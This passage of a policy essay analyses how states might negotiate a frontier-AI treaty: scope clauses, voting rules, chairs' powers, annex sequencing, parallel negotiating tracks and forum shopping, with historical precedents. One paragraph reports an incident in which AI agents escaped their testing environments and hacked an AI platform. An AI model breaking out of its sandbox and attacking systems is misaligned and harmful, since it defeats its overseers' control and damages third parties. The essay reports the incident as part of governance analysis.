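The scope clause most open to abuse would be a military exclusion like the one that applies to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. A government could exempt a training run from the treaty by having its defence ministry pay for it. The model wording leaves weapons and military operations to other forums but covers an army that trains a frontier model. Washington and Beijing would probably both resist this. A weaker version could follow the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which requires states to report reactor accidents but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that they would report these too.

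The clause on technical limits keeps 193 delegations from rewriting a compute threshold line by line. It resembles the procedure the US Congress has used for trade agreements, accepting or rejecting the whole text without amendments. The rule about two versions exists because 15 states working by consensus would each have a veto over the draft.

Open participation requires funding. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the Global Dialogue received no new funds from the regular UN budget and relies on voluntary contributions. A large donor can slow talks funded this way by withholding money. The role of companies is harder to decide, because they hold most of the technical information. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would make them members of a new AI organisation and give governments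 a veto over its basic ethical standards. The model wording lets companies speak but gives them no part in decisions, since many of them would be arguing about limits on themselves.

The chair's powers can matter as much as the voting rule. The UN climate talks never adopted a voting rule, so they work by consensus. In Cancún in 2010 the chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared a consensus over Bolivia's objection, and the decision stood. In Doha two years later, the Qatari chair did the same to Russia. The next summer Russia, Belarus and Ukraine kept one of the talks' main working bodies from adopting its agenda, and that body lost its whole two-week session. Chairs can apparently overrule a state with little means of retaliating, but overruling a larger one is risky. A recorded vote is safer because nobody can dispute afterwards whether the chair was entitled to ignore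 an objection.

The talks on plastic pollution show what happens when a mandate leaves the decision rule open. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2024. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, delegates spent about two of their five days arguing over whether they could ever vote, and did not settle it. They missed the deadline, which did no harm to states that wanted a weak treaty or none, and another session in August 2025 also closed without an agreed text.

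The clause on failure is meant to change that. It adds little legally, because states do not need the Assembly's permission to adopt a treaty among themselves. But with it, holdouts would know from the first day that delay leads to a treaty written by others, and those others would have an official draft to work from.

### How much to settle before talks begin

People who doubt that a treaty is possible often object that nobody knows what its technical rules would be. MIRI has responded by writing complete draft treaties. Other supporters think the objection is mistaken, because governments with a clear shared goal normally work out the rules while they negotiate. In trade talks, for example, each side learns what the other will not concede only after bargaining starts. On this view, it is too early to say that China or the United States would never agree, since neither has had to respond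 to a package of concessions.

Supporters of this argument can point to the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union made a counterproposal. Both governments said they wanted to eliminate the weapons, but neither would accept the other's plan. The agreements reached from 1963 onwards each dealt with one part of the problem. But the same history shows that a shared goal can be too general to help. The two governments disagreed about who would disarm first and who would inspect, and they took 17 years to find a part of the problem they could agree on.

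The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement better illustrates what goes wrong when negotiators lack a shared goal. Governments opened the talks in 2021, before they had agreed what a treaty should achieve. Some wanted a fairer distribution of vaccines, and others wanted earlier warnings or stronger health systems. The text they adopted in May 2025 includes a little of each and leaves every state in charge of its own health policy. The model mandate therefore states an aim but no threshold. The United States may or may not share that aim, given that President Trump has promised not to rein in AI, and starting talks early cannot give a decisive state an aim it lacks.

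Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose a middle course in a paper that Norway's government supported. States would first agree on the structure of a Global AI Governance Roadmap and negotiate its six annexes later. The annexes would cover the evaluation of frontier models, information integrity, access to computing infrastructure, AI in public administration, compatibility between national rules, and the roles of existing institutions. The work would take 24 months:

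- In the first six months, states would consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the list of annexes.
- Over the next year, they would hold thematic meetings based mainly on the scientific panel's work, and a chair would write an interim report.
- In the last six months, they would turn a "zero draft" into a negotiating text and send the result to the General Assembly.

The structure would let governments trade concessions across subjects. A country without data centres could support common testing of frontier models in return for access to computing power. Balakrishnan made a similar point in September, when he said that a lasting approach must give all states a meaningful stake.

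But the proposal would put little pressure on a holdout. Camelli and de Mooij describe the annexes as "frameworks rather than binding obligations", and only one of the six is about frontier models. The roadmap could prepare for a mandate but not replace one, because the Dialogue cannot negotiate.

Leaving annexes until later also risks letting a state that dislikes an agreement hold it up a second time by resisting an annex. In the pandemic agreement, governments put off the most disputed subject, which was how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. No state can sign the agreement until members adopt an annex on that subject. The model wording therefore requires the committee to adopt the framework convention and its first protocol together.

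Bayer would narrow the agenda instead. Her organisation would begin with catastrophic risks, leave out human rights and other values on which governments differ, and add optional protocols later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position at the Security Council in September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing them by any means, so a new ban would add little unless it included checks on AI companies. Amodei also proposed evaluation and verification systems, which would be harder to negotiate.

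### Three ways to combine the procedures

Governments can use more than one procedure, and the order matters. In one sequence, the United States and China write a core text and then open it to all states. In another, the Assembly adopts a mandate like the model above, and the group of 15 drafts the technical limits. In a third, talks begin in a consensus forum after a group of willing states has announced that it will proceed alone if the forum misses a deadline.

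The table shows how each would cope with four cases. It assumes that the states in the willing group can outvote a member that objects.

| Case | US–China text first | UN mandate with a technical group | Parallel tracks with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor state objects | No effect on the text | The objector loses the vote | Delay until the date, then the others proceed |
| One decisive state objects | No text | A text without that state | A text without that state, after the date |
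| Both leading powers agree but most others feel excluded | A text that binds the two, with slow accession | The others can demand changes; 65 votes of 193 can block | Any state can block the text in the consensus forum; rival treaties are possible |
| A serious incident demands a text within weeks | Fastest, if both powers are alarmed | Possible for warnings and assistance, unlikely for a cap | The willing can act quickly, perhaps without either power |

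A minor objector does the most harm under parallel tracks. If the forum's deadline were two years away, one government could delay an agreement for the full two years. The delay would end at the deadline if Washington and Beijing were ready to sign, because they could then move to the second track with everyone else.

No sequence produces an effective training cap if the United States or China objects. The second and third would at least leave a finished text, perhaps with useful safety standards. The US–China sequence would leave at most the drafts the two sides had exchanged. The objector could slow the UN sequence from inside the technical group, but it could not stop the others from submitting their own version.

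If the two leading powers agree and the rest of the world resents the deal, the UN sequence offers the most room to address other states' objections. Those states could send the technical limits back and ask for access to models, a share of the inspectors' posts or help with computing capacity. If they asked for too much, Washington and Beijing could sign their draft alone, which would turn the UN sequence into the US–China one. In the US–China sequence, other states can only join or refuse, and the two powers would need many of them to join within a couple of years, before a third country caught up.

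The best precedent for an emergency text is the response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and had drafted two conventions by 15 August, one on notification and one on assistance. States adopted both on 26 September, and the notification convention took effect a month later, six months after the accident. The experts could work quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, and neither convention required any state to close a reactor. A frontier AI committee might agree on warnings and assistance as quickly if its chair had already issued a draft, but agreeing on inspections of data centres would take much longer.

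The Security Council could be faster than any of the three sequences if no permanent member used its veto. In 2001 it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. France used its Council presidency in September 2026 to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

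It is unclear how serious an incident would have to be to prompt treaty negotiations. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which cites a brief by the UN's scientific panel. Over the next four months, governments produced the September call, the US–China incident channel and a declaration in Paris, but none of these led to negotiations. The channel might still give the two governments a place to begin after a worse incident, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, as EconoTimes reported.

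### Whether a second forum helps

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever forum is likely to produce the result a state wants. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that having many overlapping forums mainly helps powerful states, which have the resources to work in all of them and can leave one when its decisions go against them. Weaker states find it harder to build a coalition when their diplomats are split between several meetings.

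International tax negotiations support their argument. Many developing countries felt that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had dominated earlier talks, and in 2024 the General Assembly gave a UN committee a mandate to write a framework convention. Camelli and de Mooij cite the two processes as an example of tension over duplication. In February 2025 the United States walked out of the UN committee's organisational meeting, leaving a forum where it could be outvoted. It invited others to follow, but none did. In January 2026 the OECD-led group, which works by consensus, agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of its global minimum tax. Defenders of the veto on frontier AI can fairly cite this as evidence that the United States would leave a voting forum.

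The case of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is more balanced. A second track apparently pushed the major powers to negotiate, but it also gave other states a reason to reject the limit those powers were offering. The CCW refused to negotiate on these weapons in 2006, so Norway began separate talks in February 2007. By June the United States had dropped its opposition to negotiating in the CCW, and in November the CCW's parties agreed on a mandate. Norway's group adopted a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join it and supported a weaker CCW protocol, which would have allowed munitions made since 1980. By its own account, the United States would still have had to give up roughly a third of its stockpile. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the ban, blocked the protocol in 2011 because they feared that it would make the weapons respectable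 again.

A simple calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose a consensus forum has a 30 per cent chance of producing safety standards that both leading powers accept, and that such standards are worth 100. The expected value is 30. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18 per cent of AI computing power is outside the United States and China, so standards that only the other states followed might be worth 18. If *p* is the forum's chance of success once a willing group stands ready, the two tracks together are worth:

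100 × p + 18 × (1 − p)

Even if the second track reduced *p* to 0.2, the result would be 34.4, more than the forum was worth alone. The second track is worth adding unless it lowers the forum's chance of agreement below about 15 per cent. For a training cap, however, a treaty without either leading power is worth close to nothing, so the second term is close to zero and the second track is worth adding only if it makes agreement in the main forum more likely.

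A willing group on standards has already begun to form. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. On closer cooperation over incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Twenty-four states have signed the declaration, the September call or both. They include France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China or South Korea.

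Besides writing a treaty, those governments could regulate their own markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license frontier systems and bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). If the 24 states did this together, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to want a say in the rules. A deadline would also have more effect on a consensus forum if the willing group had chosen its chair, secured funding and circulated a draft beforehand.
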